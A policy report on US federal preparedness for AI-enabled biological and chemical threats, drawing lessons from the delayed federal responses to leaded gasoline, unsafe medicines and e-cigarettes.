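# Government preparedness for emerging technology risks: past federal responses and the case for an advance strategy on AI-related health threats

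## What federal preparedness means and who is responsible for it

Federal preparedness is the work a national government does before an emergency so that it can respond quickly. It includes watching for threats, writing plans, passing laws, buying medicines and training the people who will use them. In the United States, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is responsible for most of this work on health. Senators Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, want HHS to prepare for a new threat, the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to make biological or chemical weapons.

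Sen. Edward Markey's case for doing so now rests on history. In *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats*, a February 2025 press release from Sen. Ted Budd (2025), Markey said that the federal government "has fallen behind before" in dealing with the serious dangers of new technologies. He had used the same sentence to announce an earlier version of the bill (Markey, 2023). He did not say which technologies he meant in either announcement. Most people will accept the claim, but nobody can check it without a list of cases and a standard for what counts as late.

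The U.S. Senate's *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (S. 501, 2025) would give the Secretary of HHS 180 days from enactment to send Congress a strategy for the health risks of AI misuse. The strategy would cover the department's duties, its goals and the gaps in its capabilities. The bill provides no funding and grants no power over AI companies or anyone else.

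### Strategies, plans, powers and money

A strategy is one of the easiest things for a government to produce. In it, officials set goals, divide up duties and list what is missing. An operational plan is more detailed and sets out what particular teams should do, in what order and with which supplies, in the first hours and weeks of an event. A legal power is permission from Congress for an agency to do something it otherwise could not, such as letting doctors use an unapproved drug. A budget is money that Congress has set aside for the purpose. A department can write strategies and plans by itself, but it needs Congress to grant powers and money, usually through different committees and on different timetables.

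The Defense Production Act of 1950 shows that a legal power, a budget and a strategy are separate things. The act lets the president steer private industry toward the needs of national defense, but using much of that power takes money that the act does not provide. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for it since fiscal 2020, including $10 billion in 2021 for the pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Another $1 billion of the total, from July 2025, came with no written direction on how to spend it, which left the strategy to whoever held office. The administration has since steered that money toward a gas pipeline, a coal export terminal and upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

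The act lapsed from October to November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The law firm Haynes Boone explained that until Congress renewed it, agencies could not issue new "rated" contracts, which put the government at the front of a supplier's queue. The $1 billion remained in place during the lapse.

Conversely, a finished strategy can stall for lack of funding. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the stopgap funding law of September 2026 bars agencies from starting any project that had no money in fiscal 2026, until December 11 or until Congress passes a full-year budget. If HHS had finished an AI strategy that month, it would have had to wait to start any new programs in the strategy. Markey seems to allow for this, since he said the legislation should come "paired with robust federal investment in research."

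### Who does what in a health emergency

Suppose patients with an illness nobody recognizes begin arriving at one city's hospitals. Hospital staff, ambulance crews and the city or county health department respond first. The state then moves people and supplies to where they are short. Most emergencies go no further, according to *Ready When America Needs Us* (2026), from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR). ASPR is the office inside HHS that coordinates the federal medical response. For emergencies that do need federal help, it runs the National Disaster Medical System, whose teams bring medical staff and equipment and, in the worst cases, help identify the dead.

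Meanwhile, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), also part of HHS, tries to identify the illness and find out how it spreads. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), another HHS agency, decides which tests, drugs and vaccines doctors may use against it. The Department of Homeland Security does much of its work beforehand, working with the intelligence agencies to assess who might attack and with what.

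White House offices coordinate the departments' work but have no clinics or laboratories. They include the National Security Council staff, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, and a pandemic policy office that the second Trump administration emptied and then revived in spring 2026. The Department of Commerce is responsible for testing advanced AI models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

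The federal government has sometimes had capable responders but lacked the coordination to direct them. ASPR's *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026) recalls that on September 11, 2001, some federal medical teams went to staging areas that did not match the need and waited there while the larger system worked out where to send them. ASPR has an interest in telling this story because coordination is now its job, but the episode is still a clear example of the problem.

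Medical countermeasures require even more coordination than personnel. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard study of biological risk in the age of AI, defines them roughly as FDA-regulated products for diagnosing, preventing or treating illness in an emergency, whether the cause is a new infection or a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. ASPR's *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026) describes how the government obtains these products. Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies describe the threat, and an interagency body puts the worst threats on a priority list. The National Institutes of Health pay for the early science. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies for later development and sometimes buys the result, and the FDA judges whether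 the product is safe and works. According to ASPR, no single agency could take a product through the whole process.

Much of this structure dates from the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006. An all-hazards approach means building general emergency capacity, such as laboratories, spare hospital beds and a chain of command, that can be used in a hurricane, an epidemic or an attack, instead of writing a separate plan for each. This is sensible because nobody knows which emergency will come next. But an anthrax vaccine does not protect against smallpox, so the system also includes a list of specific threats.

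Congress passed the 2006 act after September 11 and Hurricane Katrina had exposed gaps in preparedness. It renewed the act in 2013 and 2019, each time making changes prompted by earlier emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025). This history gives Markey's claim only limited support, because his claim is about technologies and these laws were late responses to disasters.

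Nobody is in charge of biosecurity as a whole, and no federal agency ever has been, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* reported in August 2026. Some division of responsibility is unavoidable because biosecurity includes laboratory security, public health work and international diplomacy, but Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think responsibility is too divided. They say that HHS, Defense and Homeland Security each manage part of biological risk and that no body coordinates their work.

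Their best evidence is a gap in the government's list of critical infrastructure. The list has sixteen sectors, each with councils where companies and officials plan together. Biotechnology is not one of the sectors; it counts as a "support" branch of health care. AI developers are not on the health care council, so officials have no standing channel for sharing threat intelligence with them. There is occasional contact, and the Philadelphia Inquirer described a recent run of briefings on biological risk between OpenAI, the White House and half a dozen agencies. HHS also has a 13-member National Biodefense Science Board, whose job includes considering how advances in biotechnology may affect the nation's health and security. In October, ASPR's *HHS Seeks Experts to Help Strengthen the Nation's Health Preparedness* (2026) invited applications for seats on the board.

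### The legal tools

Three of the main emergency powers belong to the Secretary of HHS, and each needs its own declaration.

A public health emergency declaration under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act loosens some rules on grants, contracts and reporting deadlines. It lasts 90 days unless the Secretary of Health and Human Services renews it. It also makes the Public Health Emergency Fund available, but the fund holds only the money Congress has appropriated to it.

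Emergency use authorization is FDA permission to use an unapproved medical product, or an approved one in a new way. The Secretary must first declare, under a different statute, that circumstances justify such permissions. The FDA then considers whether the product's known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, whether an adequate approved alternative exists, and whether the product may be effective, which is a much lower standard than ordinary approval requires.

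The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act provides liability protection. Once the Secretary has issued a declaration under it, people harmed by a covered countermeasure generally cannot sue those who made, distributed or administered it, except for willful misconduct. The act removes one reason for companies to avoid making countermeasures but, as Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out, does not require any company to make them.

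The Defense Production Act gives the president powers over industrial production. Title I lets the government require companies to accept its contracts and fill them first. Title III lets it expand production with loans, purchases and subsidies. During COVID-19, both the Trump and Biden administrations used the act to prioritize vaccine contracts and pay producers of medical supplies to make more. Section 708 lets competing companies make agreements to plan production together, with a limited defense against antitrust claims. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues credit these agreements with helping in the pandemic but object that officials set them up only after an emergency has begun.

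They make the same complaint about the whole system, which they say reacts to declared emergencies instead of preparing for expected ones. That may be a fair description of practice, but it slightly overstates the law's limits, because the Secretary can issue both the PREP Act declaration and the one for emergency use based on a threatened emergency. The more serious limit is that the Secretary's three powers all concern the response to a threat, and none of them lets HHS restrict the technology behind it.

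These laws differ in what happens when they expire. When the Defense Production Act expires, most of its powers stop, although section 708 is among the few provisions with no end date, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains. Congress had extended the rest to September 30, 2026, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft for the stopgap law, moved the date to December 11. Many provisions of the 2006 preparedness act expired in September 2023. Congress revived several of them for short periods, but *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness* (Murphy, 2026) reports that a full renewal was still overdue in February 2026. The policies under that act continue even when their authorization expires, as Axios (2023) noted before the lapse. When Congress lets the authorization lapse,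 it mainly loses its regular chance to oversee and revise the programs.

### How late is late

A reasonable measure of a government's delay is the time from a credible warning to effective action. A warning is credible if it describes a specific danger and rests on evidence that officials could have checked at the time. Measuring from the warning, rather than from the invention of the technology, avoids blaming officials for dangers that nobody had yet described. Action is effective once it reduces the danger in practice, so publishing a strategy or passing an unenforced law is not enough.

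This measure shows how quickly a government responded, but not whether that speed was right. A long delay is not necessarily a failure, because some warnings turn out to be wrong, and a government that acted immediately on all of them would do a good deal of harm.

Between the warning and the action, a government needs four things:

- **Proof of harm**: evidence strong enough to persuade the people who must decide, and to survive a challenge in court. New technologies are at a disadvantage here, since much of the evidence about their harms comes only from wide use.
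- **Legal power**: a statute that covers the product or conduct in question.
- **Working capability**: people, products and procedures that perform on the day. In the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists designed vaccine candidates within days and regulators cleared them within months, but production on the scale the country needed lagged for a year, by the account of Sherwood-Randall and colleagues.
- **Continuity**: powers, staff and money that outlast an election or an expiry date.

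Whether a government does these in sequence or at the same time matters as much as how long each takes. Suppose that proving a harm takes ten years, passing a law five and building the capability three. Doing them in sequence would take eighteen years, compared with ten if they were done at the same time. An early strategy could therefore save years by starting the legal and practical work while evidence is still coming in, if Congress provided the authority and money. Continuity has to be maintained throughout, because losing it can send the other work back to the beginning.

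## Waiting for proof of harm: leaded gasoline

The federal government first limited lead in gasoline on health grounds in December 1973, about half a century after scientists began warning about it. For most of that time, manufacturers answered that nobody had proved harm to the public. That was largely true, but the proof they wanted would have required decades of exposure, and the lead industry paid for most of the research.

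### The additive and the first deaths

General Motors researchers discovered in 1921 that adding tetraethyl lead to gasoline stopped engine "knock", the noise an engine makes when fuel burns too fast in the cylinder. Engines that compress their fuel more tightly waste less of it, but they knock on ordinary gasoline. Charles Kettering of General Motors described the search for an additive at a federal meeting recorded in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). His team tried iodine, aniline and compounds of selenium and tellurium before tetraethyl lead, which worked at about one-thirteenth of 1 percent of the fuel. Kettering and others at the company did not believe it was the only possible choice, according to Kovarik's *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*.

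William Mansfield Clark, a professor of chemistry, gave the first warning about leaded gasoline in October 1922, when he wrote to the Public Health Service about "a serious menace to the public health". The fuel went on sale the following February.

Making the concentrated additive was deadly. In October 1924, workers at a Standard Oil refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, went violently insane. *Ethyl lead gas history* reports that seven of them died, as did ten workers at a DuPont plant and at least two in Dayton, Ohio. Kovarik gives a lower count of five deaths at the New Jersey refinery, and a speaker at the 1925 conference put the total between 11 and 15.

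These deaths proved that the concentrate could kill the people who made it, but left open whether exhaust endangered the public, since the finished fuel contained only about one part additive in 1,300.

### The conference of May 1925

The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey had set up to sell the additive, suspended sales on May 5, 1925. On May 20 Surgeon General Hugh Cumming, the head of the Public Health Service, brought together scientists, health officials, and representatives of industry and labor. He told them that no federal law let him control interstate shipments of the additive, even if it proved harmful. His agency had earlier lacked the money to investigate, so the Bureau of Mines had done so.

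Much of the argument that day was about who bore the burden of proof. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum, and said the company could abandon it only on proof of harm. Robert Kehoe, a physician who had studied the company's workers, promised that sales would stop at once if anyone showed an actual hazard. A. J. Berres of the American Federation of Labor wanted the additive banned until investigators had established that it posed no hazard.

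Alice Hamilton, Harvard's professor of industrial medicine, explained why Howard's rule would be hard to satisfy. She said that lead is a slow, cumulative poison that does not usually produce striking symptoms, and that a careful employer might control it inside a factory but nobody could control it across a country. She asked the chemists to find a substitute, noting that British chemists had replaced a poisonous coating for warplanes during the First World War, after 12 deaths.

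The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson had made a similar prediction a month earlier. In a speech quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he said poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded fuel would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens". At the conference, he used measurements of carbon monoxide in city streets to estimate that a person in heavy traffic would breathe in about half a milligram of lead a day, half the daily dose that one authority thought almost certain to cause poisoning. His estimate was rough, but it described a specific danger and officials could have checked it, so 1925 is a fair starting point for measuring the government's delay.

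Two of the public health doctors present proposed that sales stay suspended until a committee of experts had reported. The final resolution was weaker: it praised Ethyl's decision to suspend sales "temporarily" and asked the Surgeon General to appoint seven experts. They were to use only public money and report by January 1 if possible.

### What a study of 252 men could find

The committee had about seven months. It judged that it would learn more from people who had already used leaded gasoline than from a new experiment. It found such people in Dayton and Cincinnati, where some garages still had supplies of the fuel. The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) describes the study in detail.

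James Leake, a Public Health Service surgeon, and his team examined 252 adult men. Thirty-six of the drivers used ordinary gasoline and 77 used leaded. Twenty-one of the garage and filling station workers handled ordinary gasoline and 57 handled leaded. The remaining 61 men worked in factories with heavy lead dust, and Leake included them to check that his tests could detect lead poisoning. Only the doctor who took each man's work history knew which group the man was in. The other examiners measured the lead in his feces, counted red blood cells with the speckling that lead can cause, and tested his forearm strength.

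The two groups of drivers had practically identical results. Garage workers who handled leaded gasoline excreted more lead than those who did not, and the men with the most exposure excreted the most. These amounts were still small compared with those of the factory workers. More than 80 percent of the factory workers exceeded a level that only 15 percent of the garage workers who handled leaded gasoline reached. The doctors found definite symptoms of lead poisoning among the factory workers but no decisive sign of it among the men who used or handled leaded gasoline.

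In January 1926 the committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for prohibiting the fuel, provided that proper regulations controlled its sale and use. It acknowledged that its evidence was weak, because it had studied few men and their median exposure was only about two years. It warned that wider use might create very different conditions, and that even slight storage of lead in the body might in time cause poisoning or "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". The committee said that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it.

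The study was careful for its time, but it included no women or children. Its comparison groups were also a problem, because the drivers who used ordinary gasoline had lead in their bodies too, as did ten workers at the Public Health Service's laboratory. The study could detect a large difference between two groups of men in the same city, but not the slow rise in everyone's lead levels that Hamilton and Henderson feared.

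### Why nobody looked again

In 1959 another expert committee called it "regrettable" that nobody had carried out the studies its predecessor had recommended. The members wrote in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Report Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead* that they could have made a more objective decision with measurements going back to 1926.

Regulation had lapsed in much the same way. The Public Health Service drafted safety rules in 1926 for the states to adopt, and Ethyl's president promised to follow them voluntarily. No state adopted them, apparently because his promise had removed the pressure to do so. Annual use of the additive grew from 700,000 pounds in the early years to 510 million pounds in 1956, reaching the "widespread" use that the first committee had worried about.

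The 1959 committee met because Ethyl wanted to raise the maximum amount of additive from three to four cubic centimeters per gallon. Its members said they lacked the medical data to give a conclusive answer, and noted that some authorities thought people were already close to the tolerable limit of lead absorption. They accepted the increase anyway, reasoning that the available data did not point to a significantly greater hazard. The lack of evidence therefore counted in the product's favor, even though nobody had done the studies. Even if the committee had objected, the Surgeon General still had no legal power to refuse the increase.

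Most of the existing research came from the industry. Kehoe's Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati acknowledged in one of its reports that Ethyl had paid for the work. Kehoe also attended the first day of the 1959 meeting as Ethyl's medical consultant. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) say the lead industry was the main supporter of research on lead's health effects and that some researchers could not publish without its approval. They write that, as a result, the vast majority of relevant studies before the early 1970s favored the industry. The two men drafted the 1973 federal rule and fought the industry over it, so they are not neutral, but the laboratory's statement supports their account of the funding.

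Kehoe was already influencing the standard of proof in 1925, when he told the conference that the lead in samples from exposed people was of no particular importance because people with no known exposure had just as much. By that reasoning, a common amount of lead was a normal amount, and critics had to find visibly ill people to show harm. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University objected at once. Only 20 percent of the more than 500 lead workers in his records had any lead in their urine, so he doubted that it was common in people who didn't work with lead.

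The most damaging challenge came forty years later from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who had encountered lead contamination while measuring the age of the Earth. In 1965 he argued that industry had raised the amount of lead in ordinary Americans far above its natural level. If he was right, the people researchers had used as a healthy baseline were themselves contaminated.

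### A law that did not require proof of harm

In 1970, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to let the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control or ban a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". A sponsor told the House that the change would give the government its first power to order lead out of gasoline, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline*.

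The EPA gave much of the work to David Hanson, just out of graduate school, and Kenneth Bridbord, a newly trained physician. Both recall that they got it mainly because nobody else was available. The agency's first proposal, in 1972, aimed to keep lead in the air below a fixed level. Critics attacked the evidence linking lead in air to lead in blood, and the agency conceded that it could not identify an exact danger point. It then rebuilt its case around total exposure, including the contaminated dirt and dust that children swallow. An environmental group went to court to force a decision, and the final rule followed within weeks. It required refiners to cut lead to an average of half a gram per gallon over five years.

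The manufacturers sued. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington overturned the rule as arbitrary, but the full court reheard the case and upheld it by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright's majority opinion in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) rejected the standard of proof that the industry had relied on since 1925.

Wright began by arguing that "endanger" does not require actual injury, since a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. Elsewhere in the same act, Congress had allowed regulation only of pollutants with "an adverse effect" on health, and Wright concluded that the difference in wording was deliberate.

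Ethyl argued, as a fallback, that the harm must at least be probable. Wright replied that danger depends on both the likelihood of a harm and its severity, so a more severe harm can justify regulation at a lower probability. Roughly, a harm twice as bad needs to be only half as likely. Because lead poisoning is severe, a "significant" risk was enough.

The companies also wanted the EPA to show that lead from gasoline was dangerous by itself. Wright answered with a hypothetical person who gets 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood from air and another 30 from food. Neither amount alone would be a danger, but the total of 60 would be a definite threat to health. If regulators had to consider each source separately, they could hardly ever act on any of them.

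He then explained why waiting for certainty would not work for lead. The effects might appear only after a lifetime of exposure, and Americans had lived with emissions at then-current levels for 20 years at most. Researchers could not find a valid control group because everyone breathed lead, and they could not ethically expose volunteers to harmful doses. The EPA could therefore rely on many suggestive studies, none of them conclusive, as long as it reasoned rationally and did not act on "hunches or wild guesses".

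The ruling had limits. It interpreted one phrase in one statute, and it allowed the EPA to act but did not require it to. The rule it upheld also reduced lead in gasoline gradually, which Wright treated as a suitable response to a risk that was still uncertain.

### What happened to lead levels

The EPA designed the rule to cut lead emissions by 60 to 65 percent between 1971 and 1980. In a national health survey from 1976 to 1980, average blood lead fell along with the amount of lead sold in gasoline. Between that survey and 1999 to 2002, the share of children aged one to five with more than 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood dropped by 98 percent, according to Bridbord and Hanson. Congress banned the sale of leaded gasoline for road vehicles starting in 1996.

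The health rule was only partly responsible for the fall in blood lead. Lead ruins catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust, so the EPA had separately required gas stations to supply unleaded fuel for new cars. Leaded gasoline would have declined anyway as old cars wore out, though more slowly. Controls on lead paint presumably helped too. Still, *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*, a study of New Zealand's experience, concludes that removing lead from gasoline was probably the major factor in the recent fall in blood lead in the United States and elsewhere.

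The rule cost less than the industry had predicted. Opponents warned that it endangered as many as 50 refineries, but Bridbord and Hanson say that one small, old refinery closed. The harm from the delay was much larger. According to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, the current view is that leaded gasoline reduced the intelligence of millions of children worldwide and contributed to early deaths from heart and kidney disease in adults.

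### Was the 1926 decision unreasonable?

The committee's conclusion was defensible on the evidence it had. It had found no illness among users, tested its methods on men with known exposure, and limited its finding to the present. Berres wanted a ban until someone proved the fuel safe, but proving safety would have taken as many decades as proving harm.

The stronger criticism of the 1926 decision is that the government let sales resume without arranging the research on which the committee's approval depended. The next study had no budget or deadline. Nor had anyone agreed on a trigger, meaning an observable event and the action it would set off, both chosen in advance. Kehoe had promised that sales would stop if someone showed a hazard, but he had not said what would count as one.

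A second study need not have been difficult, since Leake's team had examined its 252 men in a few months. But it would have had to compare its results with those of 1926, because any new comparison group would also have been absorbing more lead. Rising lead levels might not have proved that anyone was ill, but would have undermined the claim that the amounts were normal.

Better evidence alone would not have been enough, because for the first 45 of the roughly fifty years between Henderson's warning and the 1976 ruling, no federal agency had the power to restrict leaded gasoline. The lack of evidence and the lack of legal authority probably reinforced each other, since Congress had little evidence of harm to act on and no agency had a legal duty to collect it. Once the EPA had the power, it took about three years to write a rule and a little over two more to defend it in court.

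## Agencies without the legal power to act: medicines, e-cigarettes and chatbots

The Surgeon General could not have stopped the sale of leaded gasoline even with proof of harm. The FDA has similarly lacked the power to act several times, because Congress gives it authority over particular kinds of product and new products often fall outside them. Congress closed two gaps in the law on medicines, in 1938 and 1962, each time after a drug had killed or disabled children. In 2009 it gave the FDA a way to regulate e-cigarettes, but manufacturers did not have to apply for permission to sell them until eleven years later. No comparable law covers the AI chatbots that people now use as companions, therapists and doctors.

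### Two drug laws and two disasters

In 1937 the Massengill company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid, so its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked only the mixture's appearance, taste and fragrance, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. No law required a safety test. The "Elixir Sulfanilamide" killed 71 adults and 34 children that fall.

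The FDA put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search and recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. It could legally seize the bottles only because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. If Massengill had called the product a "solution", the FDA would have had no grounds to seize it. The company paid a $26,000 fine for the misleading name, the most the law allowed. EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths* notes that selling an untested drug broke no law.

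Before the deaths, most people involved already thought the 1906 drug act obsolete, according to FDA Consumer's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981). A bill to replace it had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's official history. Congress passed it about eight months after the deaths. The 1938 act required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* explains that the FDA, which had until then mainly confiscated bad drugs, now began to review new ones.

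The 1938 act still let a drug go on sale 60 days after its maker applied unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA physician reviewing it, kept finding the safety data inadequate, and each time the 60 days began again. By the end of 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe limb defects in babies whose mothers had taken it while pregnant. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, including about 17 who were disabled in the United States. The US cases occurred partly because Merrell had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors for "investigational" use, which the law allowed.

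In October 1962 Congress ended automatic approval, tightened the rules on experimental drugs and required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The last requirement had little to do with thalidomide. Senator Estes Kefauver had been pursuing it since his 1959 hearings on the drug industry, and he got the votes because of the disaster. In both 1938 and 1962, Congress moved quickly because somebody had already written most of the bill. That counts in favor of planning ahead, although having a bill ready did not prevent the disaster in either case.

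### When is nicotine a drug?

E-cigarettes use a battery to turn liquid nicotine into a vapor that the user inhales. NJOY began importing them in 2007. On April 15, 2009, the FDA refused entry to one of its shipments because the products appeared to be unapproved combinations of a drug and a medical device. Another importer, Smoking Everywhere, sued the FDA that month, and NJOY joined the case.

The law defines a drug partly by what the seller intends. The definition covers articles "intended for use" in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and articles other than food intended to affect the structure or function of the body. Nicotine plainly affects the body, so the FDA seemed to have an easy argument that products containing it were drugs.

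The FDA had lost that argument before. In 1996 it claimed power over ordinary cigarettes for the same reason, and in 2000 the Supreme Court rejected the claim in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson*. The Court reasoned that the FDA may approve only drugs that are safe and effective for their intended use. The agency had called tobacco dangerous, so if cigarettes were drugs, it would have to ban them. The Court concluded that Congress could not have wanted a ban, since it had passed six tobacco laws since 1965 on the understanding that the FDA had no power over tobacco sold without health claims.

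Congress filled this gap with the Tobacco Control Act in June 2009, two months after the FDA stopped NJOY's shipment. The importers argued that their products fell under the new act, not the drug law. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia agreed in *Smoking Everywhere, Inc. v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2010), and the FDA appealed.

In *Sottera, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2010), the D.C. Circuit had to decide whether the Supreme Court's ruling covered only cigarettes and smokeless tobacco or every tobacco product, and it chose the broader reading. Which law applied depended on the seller's claim. NJOY took its nicotine from tobacco plants and sold it for "smoking pleasure", so it came under the tobacco law. The drug law would have applied if NJOY had sold the same vapor as a way to quit smoking.

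The FDA cited as a precedent its 1987 decision that Favor, a small tube for inhaling nicotine vapor, was an unapproved drug, even though the maker made no health claims. The judges replied that nobody had tested that decision in court. The FDA also warned that losing the case would severely hamper any effort to steer e-cigarettes toward healthier forms. The judges answered that the Tobacco Control Act already gave the agency broad power over how companies make, advertise and sell tobacco products.

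That was true in principle, but the act applied immediately only to cigarettes, loose cigarette tobacco and smokeless tobacco. HHS had to issue a regulation before the act could cover any other tobacco product. So after December 2010, the FDA could not treat ordinary e-cigarettes as drugs and had not yet brought them under the tobacco law.

The FDA's evidence of harm was also weak. In July 2009 the agency had reported finding diethylene glycol, the solvent in the 1937 elixir, in an e-cigarette cartridge it tested. The finding was a good reason to worry about quality control, but it did not show that anyone had fallen ill. The district judge observed that the agency had cited no evidence that e-cigarettes had harmed anyone.

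### Seven years for a rule and four more for applications

The FDA proposed its regulation in April 2014 and finalized it in May 2016. Until it took effect that August, no federal law prohibited shops from selling e-cigarettes to children, though many states had their own bans.

The regulation also brought in premarket review, which requires FDA authorization for any tobacco product that was not on the market by February 15, 2007. The maker must show that selling the product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health", and the FDA must consider both smokers who might quit and nonsmokers who might start. Almost every e-cigarette was newer than 2007, so enforcing the requirement immediately would have made almost all of them illegal. The FDA instead gave companies already selling e-cigarettes two years to apply, which it later extended to November 2018, and let them keep selling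 for a further year while it reviewed their applications.

In August 2017 the FDA postponed the deadline to 2022 and let products stay on sale until it reached a decision, with no time limit. Pediatricians and health groups sued. In 2019 a federal court in Maryland ruled that the FDA had exceeded its authority, and later set a deadline of September 9, 2020. These dates come from the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which began a later lawsuit over the same issue.

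The government's National Youth Tobacco Survey asks students whether they have vaped in the past 30 days. The table shows its results for high school students alongside the main steps. The survey usually takes place in the first half of the year, so each figure mostly reflects vaping just before the step it appears with.

| Year | Federal step | High school students who vaped |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | FDA announces that it will regulate e-cigarettes as tobacco | 1.5% |
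| 2014 | FDA proposes the regulation | 13.4% |
| 2016 | Regulation takes effect | 11.3% |
| 2017 | FDA postpones applications to 2022 | 11.7% |
| 2018 | Original deadline for applications passes | 20.8% |
| 2019 | Court overturns the postponement | 27.5% |
| 2020 | New deadline for applications | 19.6% |
| 2022 | Congress extends the law to synthetic nicotine | 14.1% |
| 2025 | No major change | 7.1% |

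Youth vaping surged after the 2017 postponement. In March 2019, Scott Gottlieb, the commissioner who had approved the postponement, acknowledged an "epidemic-level rise." The original schedule would not have prevented most of that rise, although health groups blame the postponement for it. Under that schedule, companies that applied on time could have kept selling until November 2019, after both the 2018 and 2019 surveys. An earlier deadline might have driven out companies with weak applications, but only from late 2018 on.

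The seven years before the regulation probably mattered more. Youth e-cigarette use grew about ninefold between 2011 and 2014, while the FDA was still drafting it. By 2016 the industry was so large that the agency thought it had to phase in the law. Juul, whose small, high-nicotine device became the favorite of American teenagers, went on sale in 2015. If the regulation had been in force by then, Juul would have needed authorization before its first sale.

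### The case for leaving e-cigarettes on sale

Gottlieb had a public health reason for the postponement. In July 2017 he announced a plan to cut the nicotine in ordinary cigarettes to levels that would not sustain addiction, and he wanted smokers to have a less harmful alternative. Most of the harm from smoking comes from burning tobacco, which e-cigarettes don't do. The FDA (2026) still makes this argument, noting that more than 25 million Americans smoke.

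There is decent evidence that e-cigarettes help smokers quit. *A Randomized Trial of E-Cigarettes versus Nicotine-Replacement Therapy* (Hajek et al., 2019) followed 886 British smokers assigned to either e-cigarettes or products such as patches and gum. After a year, 18 percent of the e-cigarette group had stopped smoking, compared with 9.9 percent of the others. However, most of those who quit with e-cigarettes were still vaping, and everyone in the trial had weekly counseling for at least four weeks, which people who buy e-cigarettes at a store do not get.

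This argument supports authorizing some e-cigarettes more than it supports suspending the review, because Congress had asked the FDA to weigh the benefits to adult smokers against the risks to teenagers for each product. The best defense of suspending the review is that a hurried one might have removed most products at once and sent some of their users back to cigarettes.

### Enforcement up to 2026

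In 2020 the FDA concentrated its enforcement on flavored cartridges like Juul's. Teenagers moved to disposable e-cigarettes, and the agency later observed a "ten-fold increase" in high school students' use of flavored ones. Some manufacturers switched to synthetic nicotine and argued that the FDA had no power over them, because the law defined a tobacco product as one made or derived from tobacco. Congress changed the law in 2022 to close that loophole.

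The FDA went on to reject applications for millions of products, most of them flavored. By July 2026 it had authorized 45 e-cigarettes, but it authorized no flavors other than tobacco or menthol until May 2026. Yet *E-Cigarette and Nicotine Pouch Use Among Youth, United States, 2025* (Seaman Jones, Cordova and Hoffmeyer, 2026) found that 62 percent of the students who vaped in the 2025 survey used fruit flavors. All fruit-flavored products on sale at the time were unauthorized. The most popular brand by far was Geek Bar, made in Shenzhen, China.

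In 2025, 5.2 percent of middle and high school students vaped, or about 1.44 million. That is a large fall from 2019, but only 36 percent of the schools asked to join the survey did so, which makes the estimate less certain than its margin of error suggests. The cause of the fall is also hard to determine. Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in December 2019. An outbreak of severe lung injuries that year, mostly linked to cannabis vapes, frightened many users, and the pandemic then closed schools.

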